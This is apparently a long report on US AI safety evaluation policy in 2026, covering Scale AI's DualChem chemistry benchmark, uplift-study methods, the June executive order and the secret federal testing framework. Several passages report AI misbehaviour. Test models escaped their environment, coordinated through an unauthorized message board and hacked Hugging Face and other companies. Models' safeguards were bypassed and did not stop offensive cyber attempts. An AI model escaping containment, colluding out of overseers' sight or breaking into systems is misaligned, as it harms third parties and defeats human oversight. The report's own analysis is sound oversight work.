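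## Scale AI and NIST's joint chemistry benchmark

NIST needs good tests to make use of its access to models. In February 2025, the NIST center and Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells training data and evaluations, announced a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) to work on such tests. The first result, DualChem, came out on October 28, 2026. It is a benchmark, a standardized set of questions or tasks for comparing models, and covers dual-use chemistry, meaning knowledge that can serve either legitimate research or an attack.

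### Who did what

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, traced the partnership to the company's early contacts with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale knew how to build hard tests, while the government understood the risks and could bring specialists together. Scale asked which national security subject to start with, and the government chose chemistry. In late 2024, the center had already asked the public how to assess the dangers of AI models for chemistry and biology, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) urged it to clarify which of those models would need safeguards.

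According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), the center and other federal experts advised on the benchmark's scope and on its taxonomy, which sorts questions into types, while Scale contributed its experience in evaluation and ran the models. The government therefore seems to have had more influence over the test's questions than over how Scale graded the answers and presented the results.

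The project took 20 months, during which the Commerce Department renamed the center twice. Federal agencies cannot pay companies under a CRADA, so Scale had to pay for its own share of the work. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in other subjects. That sounds optimistic given how long the first benchmark took, but a second should go faster now that the two sides have a contract and a method.

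### The questions and the scoring

DualChem has 600 questions. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level expertise reviewed them before Scale added them to the test. The subjects include molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation (checking that a product is what the chemist meant to make) and information management.

Many safety tests use openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse by recognizing alarming words. DualChem's questions are meant to resemble what a graduate student might ask when an experiment goes wrong. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, gave FedScoop the example of a question about how to synthesize a protein. The same process could produce a useful material or a harmful one, and the question's wording doesn't show which one the person wants.

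Scale keeps the questions from developers. Questions from a widely circulated test can end up in the training data for later models, which may then score well by memorizing the answers. Fenkell called this overfitting and argued that it is why governments need their own tests. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, announced in July, would also grade models on exclusive data.

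Because the benchmark is secret, outside chemists cannot check whether the questions are sensible or the official answers correct. The secrecy is also hard to keep, because to test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, Scale has to send the questions there and rely on the developer not to train on them.

Scale measured how many questions each model answered correctly and checked whether it recognized a question as dual-use and then refused to answer. In a separate exercise, models scored the severity of scenarios that experts had already labeled benign or harmful, and Scale compared the models' judgments with the experts'.

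Correctness scores are harder to interpret when models can refuse. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, a model that can answer correctly but refuses gets the same score as one that can't. The problem is probably modest in DualChem, since models gave substantive answers most of the time.

### What the models did

Scale tested more than 30 models. On average, they answered about 50 percent of the 600 questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. The best score is more useful for assessing security risk, because an attacker can choose which model to use. The average depends on which models Scale included, and adding weak ones would lower it without reducing that risk.

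Sehwag was most surprised that models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and then answered it anyway. Across the models, recognizing a risk was only weakly connected to refusing to help.

This is less alarming than it may seem, because Scale chose questions that have legitimate uses, and a model that refused every one it flagged would turn away many students and working chemists. Ideally, a model would refuse more often when the danger is high and the benefit low, but Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers did not see this pattern.

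Models' severity ratings matched those of the experts only weakly and varied a lot from case to case. A model trained to refuse whatever it rated as dangerous would therefore refuse many of the wrong questions. Sehwag concluded that refusals alone may not be enough protection in ambiguous cases. That seems right, and it supports using safeguards that consider more than a single question, such as checking who the user is or watching for a suspicious series of requests.

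### What accuracy reveals about danger

Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends treating safety evaluations like any other experiment. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. DualChem's accuracy score measures whether a model can answer certain written chemistry questions. The score supports the claim that the best models know a good deal of chemistry that could be misused, but not a claim about how likely an attack is.

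One reason is that making a dangerous substance takes many steps. If a procedure has ten steps and a model has an independent 67 percent chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.67<sup>10</sup>, or about 2 percent. In practice the steps would not be independent, and a competent user could notice that a step had failed and ask again, so the real figure could be much higher. The calculation shows only that a score of 67 percent on separate questions is compatible with a wide range of success rates on a whole procedure.

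Even if a model answers every question about purification, an attacker still needs a laboratory, materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to avoid notice.

Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) examines the same gap in biology between what evaluations of AI models measure and an actual estimate of risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, recommends asking how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. Uplift studies try to answer part of that question by testing people as well as models.

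### How researchers measure uplift

In a simple uplift study, researchers give the same task to two groups of people, only one of which may use a model, and compare the results. They assign people to the groups at random, so that one group doesn't happen to contain all the best chemists. Uplift is then the difference between the groups' success rates:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

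Consider an invented study with 300 chemistry students, 100 in each of three groups, who have an afternoon to plan a harmless synthesis.

| What the students may use | Students who succeed | Advantage of the model group |
|---|---|---|
| Only what they know | 5 of 100 | 25 percentage points |
| The internet, without AI | 20 of 100 | 10 percentage points |
| The internet and a model | 30 of 100 | |

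The model's apparent effect depends heavily on the comparison group. The gain is 25 points over students working from memory, but internet access accounts for 15 of those points. For security, the appropriate comparison is usually with students who have internet access but no AI (the middle row), since attackers can already search the web. Researchers now have to take some care to keep that group free of AI, because search engines display AI-written answers.

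Even the 10-point gain could be due to chance. With 100 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2 to +22 points, a range that includes no effect from the model. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 4 to 16 points. Good uplift studies are expensive partly because they need large groups.

In DualChem, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 percent without a model and about 48 percent with one, a gain of about 16 points. Scale's announcement doesn't give the number of participants, the models they used or what they could look up without a model, all of which affect how to interpret the gain. If participants worked from memory when they had no model, some of the gain would come from having anything to consult.

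Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get, but participants with chemistry degrees are novices only compared with specialists. The result applies to people with some training, who may well be the more worrying group. It does not show whether a model would help a complete beginner or an experienced chemist.

Scale had already taken part in a similar study in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices with language models to novices with only the internet, on tasks that took up to 13 hours. The group with models was 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had scores on four of the benchmarks, and the novices with models beat them on three. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting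 sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

The biology result looks much larger than DualChem's, but the two are hard to compare because complete novices start from a lower score, so the same number of additional correct answers produces a larger ratio. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping. DualChem may show a similar pattern, because the assisted graduates scored 48 percent, well below the best model's 67 percent. If so, people were not getting all the help the models could give, and measured uplift could rise as people learn to use the models, even if the models don't improve.

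Both studies tested people on a computer, but a trial in the laboratory got a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either models or the internet alone on tasks that together simulated a way of producing a virus from genetic material. About 5.2 percent of those with models completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. These percentages represent about four and five people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect on completion.

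The trial used models from mid-2025, which often gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalyzed the participants' conversations and found, for example, a model recommending the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of assembling them. A 2026 model got both right. The reanalysis suggests that poor advice contributed to the novices' failure, which many people had attributed to a lack of practical skill that no text could teach. Testing whether better advice is enough would require repeating the trial with current models. For DualChem, this means that a higher score on written questions need not mean success at the bench, and that a laboratory result can become outdated within a year or so.

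### NIST's draft on uplift studies

On November 24, 2026, four weeks after Scale released DualChem, the NIST center published the first public draft of NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" means AI). The agency is still taking comments, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so the practices could change. Following them will be voluntary.

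NIST had already published a draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST says the draft covers, among other things, when such benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation. DualChem's scores for the 30 models are benchmark results, and only its comparison among chemistry graduates measures uplift.

DualChem predates the draft, which isn't final, so grading the benchmark as compliant or not would be unfair. It meets the basic definition of an uplift study because Scale measured people with and without a model. It does less well on the details that would let a government judge the danger. CSIS offers a useful list of these details, which it compares to the approach in NIST's guidance on misuse.

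| What evaluators should specify | What DualChem provides |
|---|---|
| The harmful outcome and the level of concern | Dual-use laboratory questions, but no score in Scale's announcement that would count as too dangerous |
| The attacker and the tools the attacker already has | People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry; their other tools are not described in the announcement |
| The obstacle that the model removes | Lack of knowledge, but not lack of materials or practical skill |
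| The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise needed | A change in the accuracy of answers |

The uplift draft will also have to deal with people's growing dislike of working without AI. The nonprofit METR ran into this problem when it studied software developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that more developers were declining to take part because they might have to do some tasks without AI. Those who expected AI to help them most were probably the most likely to decline, so the study would have underestimated the benefit.

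*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot of a newer study design in which every participant uses AI. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

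This comparison would suit a developer or agency that wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one. But it doesn't measure how much either model adds to what someone could do with a search engine and a textbook. If each new model added only a little, every release could look acceptable while the total danger kept growing. NIST would also need an occasional comparison with people who have no AI.

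### Scale's interests

Scale makes money from testing AI and can sell more tests when governments worry more about models. Its main conclusions fit this interest. Sehwag writes that refusals may not be enough and that independent assessments can help officials who make policy or buy AI. Fenkell hopes DualChem will be a "blueprint" for further work with the government. A successful first project could also help Scale win paid contracts.

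Scale also has ties to the companies whose models it evaluates. In June 2025, four months after the agreement with NIST, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale has sold training data to other developers too, including OpenAI and Google, although both reportedly cut back after Meta's investment. These ties give Scale reasons to avoid embarrassing its customers and to be harder on Meta's competitors than on Meta.

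Scale sells tests, so it could gain from alarming results, but it also supplies developers, so it could gain from reassuring ones. It is unclear which results a developer would want from DualChem, because high accuracy makes a model look both more capable and more dangerous. Company-funded research in medicine tends to favor the funder. DualChem's findings, however, are unflattering to the AI industry as a whole, which is some evidence that Scale did not distort them to please its customers.

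Scale sells training data, which creates a more specific risk. If the same chemists wrote both the secret test questions and the training data, a model could benefit from material much like the test without anyone intending it. Scale would need to keep separate staff and records for the two kinds of work, and NIST should be able to inspect the arrangement.

Scale responds to the broader concern by saying that it supplies the measurements and the government decides what they mean. Fenkell told FedScoop that officials must analyze the findings and "ultimately make the policy decisions". This division of labor is reasonable and would keep Scale from deciding which models are safe enough to use. But whoever writes the questions and grades the answers has already influenced the analysis. An official who receives only a score of 67 percent can't tell whether the questions were too easy or the grading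 too generous.

The government could check much of this itself. NIST employs chemists, who could regrade a random sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. The center could also run the questions on a few models and compare its scores with Scale's, or ask a university to write a smaller set on the same subjects. If the rankings changed much, officials would know not to rely on DualChem alone. Each check takes staff time, and the center has little to spare.

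## The June 2026 executive order and the secret testing framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for testing AI models before release, alongside the NIST center's agreements with developers. The Treasury Department leads this effort with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA helps protect civilian networks. Officials finished the rules by the start of August but showed them only to selected companies.

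### Mythos and the abandoned May draft

The Trump White House began by loosening federal AI policy, but by early May 2026 it was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The main reason was Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find software security flaws unusually quickly. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to a limited group of companies and organizations, which used it to look for flaws.

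A model like this is most valuable to whoever gets it first. A bank that has it a month before criminals do can find and fix many of its own security flaws in time. If both get it on the same day, the criminals need only one flaw that the bank hasn't fixed yet. Early access for defenders became a central part of the order.

CISA, which might have been expected to lead the response, had lost many employees. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA played a secondary role, while the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, led early calls with industry.

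Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected the draft a few hours before, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that neither Cairncross nor Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent knew in advance that Trump would postpone the signing.

The lobbying firm BGR compared the rejected draft with the signed order and found two notable differences. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other partners. The signed order cuts that limit to 30 days, though some industry officials had wanted 14. The order also routes NIST's advice through the secretary of commerce. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry" but thought Trump had signed practically the same document as the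 draft.

The shorter window still matters because leading developers release new models every few weeks or months, and a competitor could easily bring out something better during a 90-day review. But 30 days is not long for testers. The UK institute could not find the upper limit of o1's capabilities in the time it had, and current models can do far more.

### Section 3, step by step

In section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the testing system, in consultation with NIST and several White House officials. It works as follows:

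1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret way of measuring models' cyber capabilities, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the military.
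3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The terms must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, and guard against cyberattacks and disloyal insiders.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early, partly to make critical infrastructure more secure.

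The order also rules out reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, so developers don't need the government's permission under that section to build or release a model. But the clause doesn't limit agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The order gives the government up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe this as a period before public release. The partners may then have the model to themselves, and the order doesn't limit for how long, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The order also sets no minimum for the government's period, so a company could offer only three days.

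The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking would fall below the threshold, although it might worry the government just as much. The NIST center's testing agreements cover more than cyber capabilities.

Because the benchmark is classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the criteria also won't go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. It adds that foreign developers may hesitate to submit a model to a US intelligence agency because their own governments could object.

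The NSA is well qualified to judge hacking ability because finding weaknesses in software is part of its job. It also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign systems and a flaw is more useful for that while it remains unfixed. A civilian agency such as NIST does not have this conflict, but its director is only consulted through the commerce secretary, and Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted that the order gives the NIST center no role.

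The order's wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA director decides. The sentence assigning "such a determination" to the director directly follows a passage about both setting the threshold and sharing assessments with developers and researchers. BGR and Ropes & Gray read it as the decision on which models are covered. Senator Ted Budd, in a letter to the White House (Budd (2026)), read it as the decision on when to share assessments. If Budd is right, the NSA also controls how much companies and outside researchers learn from the tests.

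### The clearinghouse and joint research

Trump also told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. Without coordination, five companies might use AI to scan the same popular program, send its maintainers five reports of the same flaw and leave less popular programs unchecked.

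The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE. It did not name the participating companies or explain the terms, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued the government for records on both GOLD EAGLE and the testing framework, so it makes the strongest case it can against secrecy in its court filings. The filings are also among the most detailed public accounts of events since June.

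GOLD EAGLE depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. The law lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress later extended it to September 30, 2026. At the launch, a senior official conceded that without another renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate passed an extension to December 11. Extensions of two or three months are a poor basis for a permanent clearinghouse, because a company's lawyers have to check each time whether it can keep sharing.

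Funding for the clearinghouse is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for fiscal 2027. Ropes & Gray warned that someone suing a participating company could later subpoena the company's reports of flaws.

On June 5, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, mainly to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. In it, he directed the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director to work with companies on protecting data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this work could include joint testing, research and development, information sharing, and technical help.

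This is the part of the June package closest to a joint research program. The memorandum also asks agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steering and controlling models are central problems in AI safety, so companies and agencies could do useful research in pursuing this goal. However, most of the planned cooperation has the narrower purpose of protecting AI from thieves and attackers, and intelligence agencies are unlikely to publish much of what they learn.

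### How voluntary the tests are

Developers can legally decline to take part in the framework, but events in June and July suggest that a leading company would think hard before doing so.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department cited national security. The order covered all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

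The department used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is why the order covered people in Anthropic's own offices. The government had never before used this power to control access to an AI model.

Anthropic complained in its public statement, reproduced in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a method to bypass something, presumably the models' safeguards. The government first let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on June 30.

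Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), his larger complaint was that the government has great power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for when to use it. CEPA, a think tank on US–European relations, argued that the suspension hurt cyber defenders, who lost access to the models along with everyone else.

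Every developer learned from the suspension that the government could take a product off the market on a Friday evening without a public explanation, and companies had to consider this when deciding how to respond to the government's requests. The suspension was not a penalty for refusing a test, since the framework did not exist yet and Anthropic had already released the models.

The companies mostly agreed. In late June, OpenAI limited access to its new models to government-vetted partners, at the government's request and without any public order. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported that officials then worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google announced on July 21 that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. All this happened before the framework was ready.

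Fear of another suspension is only one possible explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had testing agreements with the NIST center, and companies benefit when government experts find a weakness before criminals do. But a source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). Anthropic had reason to know what could happen if it lost the government's favor, because the administration had labeled it a supply chain risk earlier in the year after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

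Officials have reportedly also asked that US agencies test new models before the UK AI Security Institute does. This fits the order, under which the government sees a covered model before any other trusted partner. It is unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If US agencies test first, a company with a fixed release date might have only a few days for British testing, or none. Anthropic's decision not to give the UK institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's September release is consistent with this kind of pressure, but it doesn't show that the request was the cause.

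The Congressional Research Service worried about the opposite problem, that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps in coverage. So far the largest American developers have been more cooperative than that. But their cooperation depends on what officials might do to them, which can change when the officials change. Informal pressure is also hard to apply evenly. Export controls are a much more serious threat to a company with many foreign customers and employees than to one that sells mostly in the United States. A company on good terms with the White House may also worry less about pressure than one that has fought with the Pentagon.

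Over time, participation could also become a normal standard of care, as Ropes & Gray warns and as Wallsten and Oh Lam described for NIST's voluntary guidance. Unlike the secret testing framework, however, NIST's guidance is available for companies to read.

### The halt on public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the NIST center to pause its public reports on model evaluations while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the Journal's report. The center could still test models and share its findings inside the government.

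The instruction was part of a dispute over who should test models. Some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger center a week earlier. Asked about the dispute, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described Trump's AI agenda as a "whole-of-government effort".

Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios on June 26. He accepted that the NSA had expertise the government needed and that foreign theft and sabotage of AI were real dangers. But he asked them to let the center continue its work alongside the other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible". For his most concrete argument, he cited the serious security flaws the center had reported publicly in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Businesses can use such findings when deciding which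 model to adopt, but only if the government publishes them.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, raised narrower complaints in an August 13 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He cited reports that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although it was supposed to study both under the AI Action Plan. He also objected to the center's lack of a permanent director. Chris Fall had resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in. Khanna asked for answers by September 1.

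The halt was less complete than the early reports suggested. Since June, the center has published or contributed to at least four items:

| Date (2026) | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July | Preliminary assessment, with the UK institute | Hacking abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI |
| August | Evaluation of GLM-5.3 | A model from the Chinese company Z.ai |
| October | DualChem, published by Scale AI with advice from the center | Chemistry knowledge in more than 30 models |
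| November | Draft practices for uplift studies | How to measure the help that people get from AI |

The assessment of Kimi K3 found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The public report covered the kind of capability that worried the White House, and it came out while agencies were still working on the framework. Either the halt never applied to Chinese models or officials made an exception.

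None of the four describes the center's own tests of an unreleased American model. The center had published little about such tests before June, apart from its 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so the halt ended little existing public reporting. It may have prevented more reports than it ended, since the center had signed agreements with three more American developers only a month earlier.

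### The August framework

On August 3, a White House official announced that the framework was finished but declined to explain its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. On August 4, officials went over the framework at the White House with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Participants agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

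Most public information about the contents comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings, especially those cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Their account differs from the order in several places.

| | Executive order, June | Framework, as sources described it in August |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
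| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded, with no restrictions once released |
| Stage of development | Developers can ask about models under development | Developers should submit models as close to release as possible |
| Security | Protection against leaks, theft and insiders | Storage in high-security environments and detailed logs of who uses the model |
| Developer's own staff | Not mentioned | Limited access during the 30-day review |
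| Reviewers | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |

The vague definition makes it hard for a developer somewhat behind the leaders to tell whether its next model is "state-of-the-art". Such a company may also not have attended the meeting where it could have asked. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out.

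Excluding open models makes some sense after release, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but less before release, when an American developer could still delay publication or add safeguards. The exclusion also leaves out Chinese open-weight models, a major concern in Washington, though Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer anyway. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

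The exclusion spares smaller developers of open models a review, but some fear that customers will regard closed models as "government-approved" and prefer them.

A more serious drawback of the instruction to submit nearly finished models is that a model can cause harm before it is submitted. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The OpenAI incident, at least, involved an unreleased model.

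A review in the last month before release would come too late to prevent an accident like that. The limit on employees' access might help for those 30 days, because the developer's own staff and agents would use the model less. But a company can use a model internally for months before it is ready for review. Testing early versions would address this risk better, though the results would be less informative about the finished product. The government could ask for both, but its testers would have more work.

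### Attempts to get the text

Protect Democracy requested the framework's text from four agencies on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. Cairncross's office replied that limited resources would keep it from answering within 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on September 1.

A week later, 28 organizations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy & Technology, sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually wants more regulation. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described growing pressure on the White House since the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's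 release of its Astra model.

The White House science office responded quickly to the lawsuit, handing over 132 pages by September 15. Protect Democracy shared them with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry. Officials had blacked out nearly everything. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reports that he learned little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

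Later in September, the two sides in the lawsuit reached an agreement. But in November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office had declined to produce key documents despite that agreement. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

Freedom of Information Act exemptions, including the one for companies' confidential information, could cover parts of the framework. The exemption for internal deliberations fits less well because the text is final and officials have shown it to companies.

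On November 8, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the NIST center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Closer contact could help the center's findings reach people who can act on them, but it also risks letting political staff see unwelcome results before the center makes them public. Public reports would at least let outsiders compare the center's findings with what the White House announced.

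Jay Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Nextgov/FCW. That report may provide another official account of the government's plans in early 2027.

### Arguments over secrecy

Officials have given little public explanation for withholding the framework. An unnamed White House official acknowledged that the document was unclassified but told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside criticism or something else.

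There is a reasonable security case for secrecy, and it is strongest for the benchmark. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them to stay below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service could learn which attack methods American testers know about and which they have overlooked. Scale AI keeps its chemistry questions secret for a similar reason.

Abbate and Lekas warned that descriptions of safeguards can help attackers, and detailed test reports can too. Security researchers usually handle this risk by giving a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. The same practice would justify delaying some of the NIST center's reports, but not withholding all of them indefinitely.

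There is also a reason to keep the list of trusted partners private. An organization with early access to a powerful hacking model is an attractive target for spies, and a published list would identify those organizations. The Congressional Research Service had the same concern about the government's own systems.

These arguments apply to little of the framework itself. Trump's order classified the benchmark but not the framework, and critics have mostly respected that distinction. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for choosing them, but explicitly excludes the benchmarks and thresholds. The 28 organizations likewise accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions.

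An attacker would probably gain little from learning the length of the review, the office in charge or a company's right to appeal. Whether to disclose the names of participants is less clear, for the reason just given, but the government could publish the criteria without the names.

Secrecy also gives companies that attended the August meeting an advantage over their smaller competitors, which cannot plan their releases around the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this objection. The choice of trusted partners could affect competition even more. If one bank gets a model early and repairs its systems, its competitors stay exposed for longer. They have no way to find out why the government passed them over, so even widespread favoritism would be difficult to detect.

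The framework influences when the public gets a model and who gets it first. This weakens one possible defense of the White House's secrecy, that the framework is voluntary and so only the companies that take part need to know its terms. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

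Critics disagree about what should replace the present arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees it as a "de facto licensing regime" and fears that it will be more arbitrary than anything President Biden proposed. Representative Lori Trahan wants more government oversight, but in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Publishing the framework would help both of them make their case, which may be one reason such different groups signed the same letter.

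Protect Democracy also argues that secrecy hinders safety research. It contrasts the government with OpenAI, which on August 26 published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts from the AI agents. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board and that some 700 had joined the attack. Other developers can use these findings to improve their tests, but they can't find out whether the government's review looks for the same behavior.

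The comparison is a little generous to OpenAI, because the attack it described was already over, it could choose what to include, and a benchmark in current use is more sensitive. Still, the two reports show that outsiders can examine a serious security failure closely and publish a good deal about it within weeks.

The government could allow some checking without publishing everything. Members of Congress with access to classified information could review the benchmark, and outside assessors, which the Federation of American Scientists has proposed, could examine how officials apply it. Congress also has some leverage because GOLD EAGLE depends on the liability protections in the 2015 information-sharing law. Before agreeing to a long renewal of that law, members could ask to see the terms of the clearinghouse and of the testing framework that came with it.

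## Research led by companies and research led by government

Federal agencies do only part of the safety research they rely on. AI companies do much of the rest, sometimes jointly and sometimes with outside reviewers to whom they give access. The United Kingdom has gone further than the United States in building a public alternative, an institute with far more money and staff than the NIST center. Company-led and government-led research both depend on developers' consent for access to unreleased models. They differ more in who chooses the research questions and who decides what to publish.

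### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, on July 26, 2023, five days after the White House announced the voluntary commitments. They pledged to share best practices with each other, lawmakers and researchers, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is much narrower than TechNet because its members, which also fund it, are companies that build frontier models.

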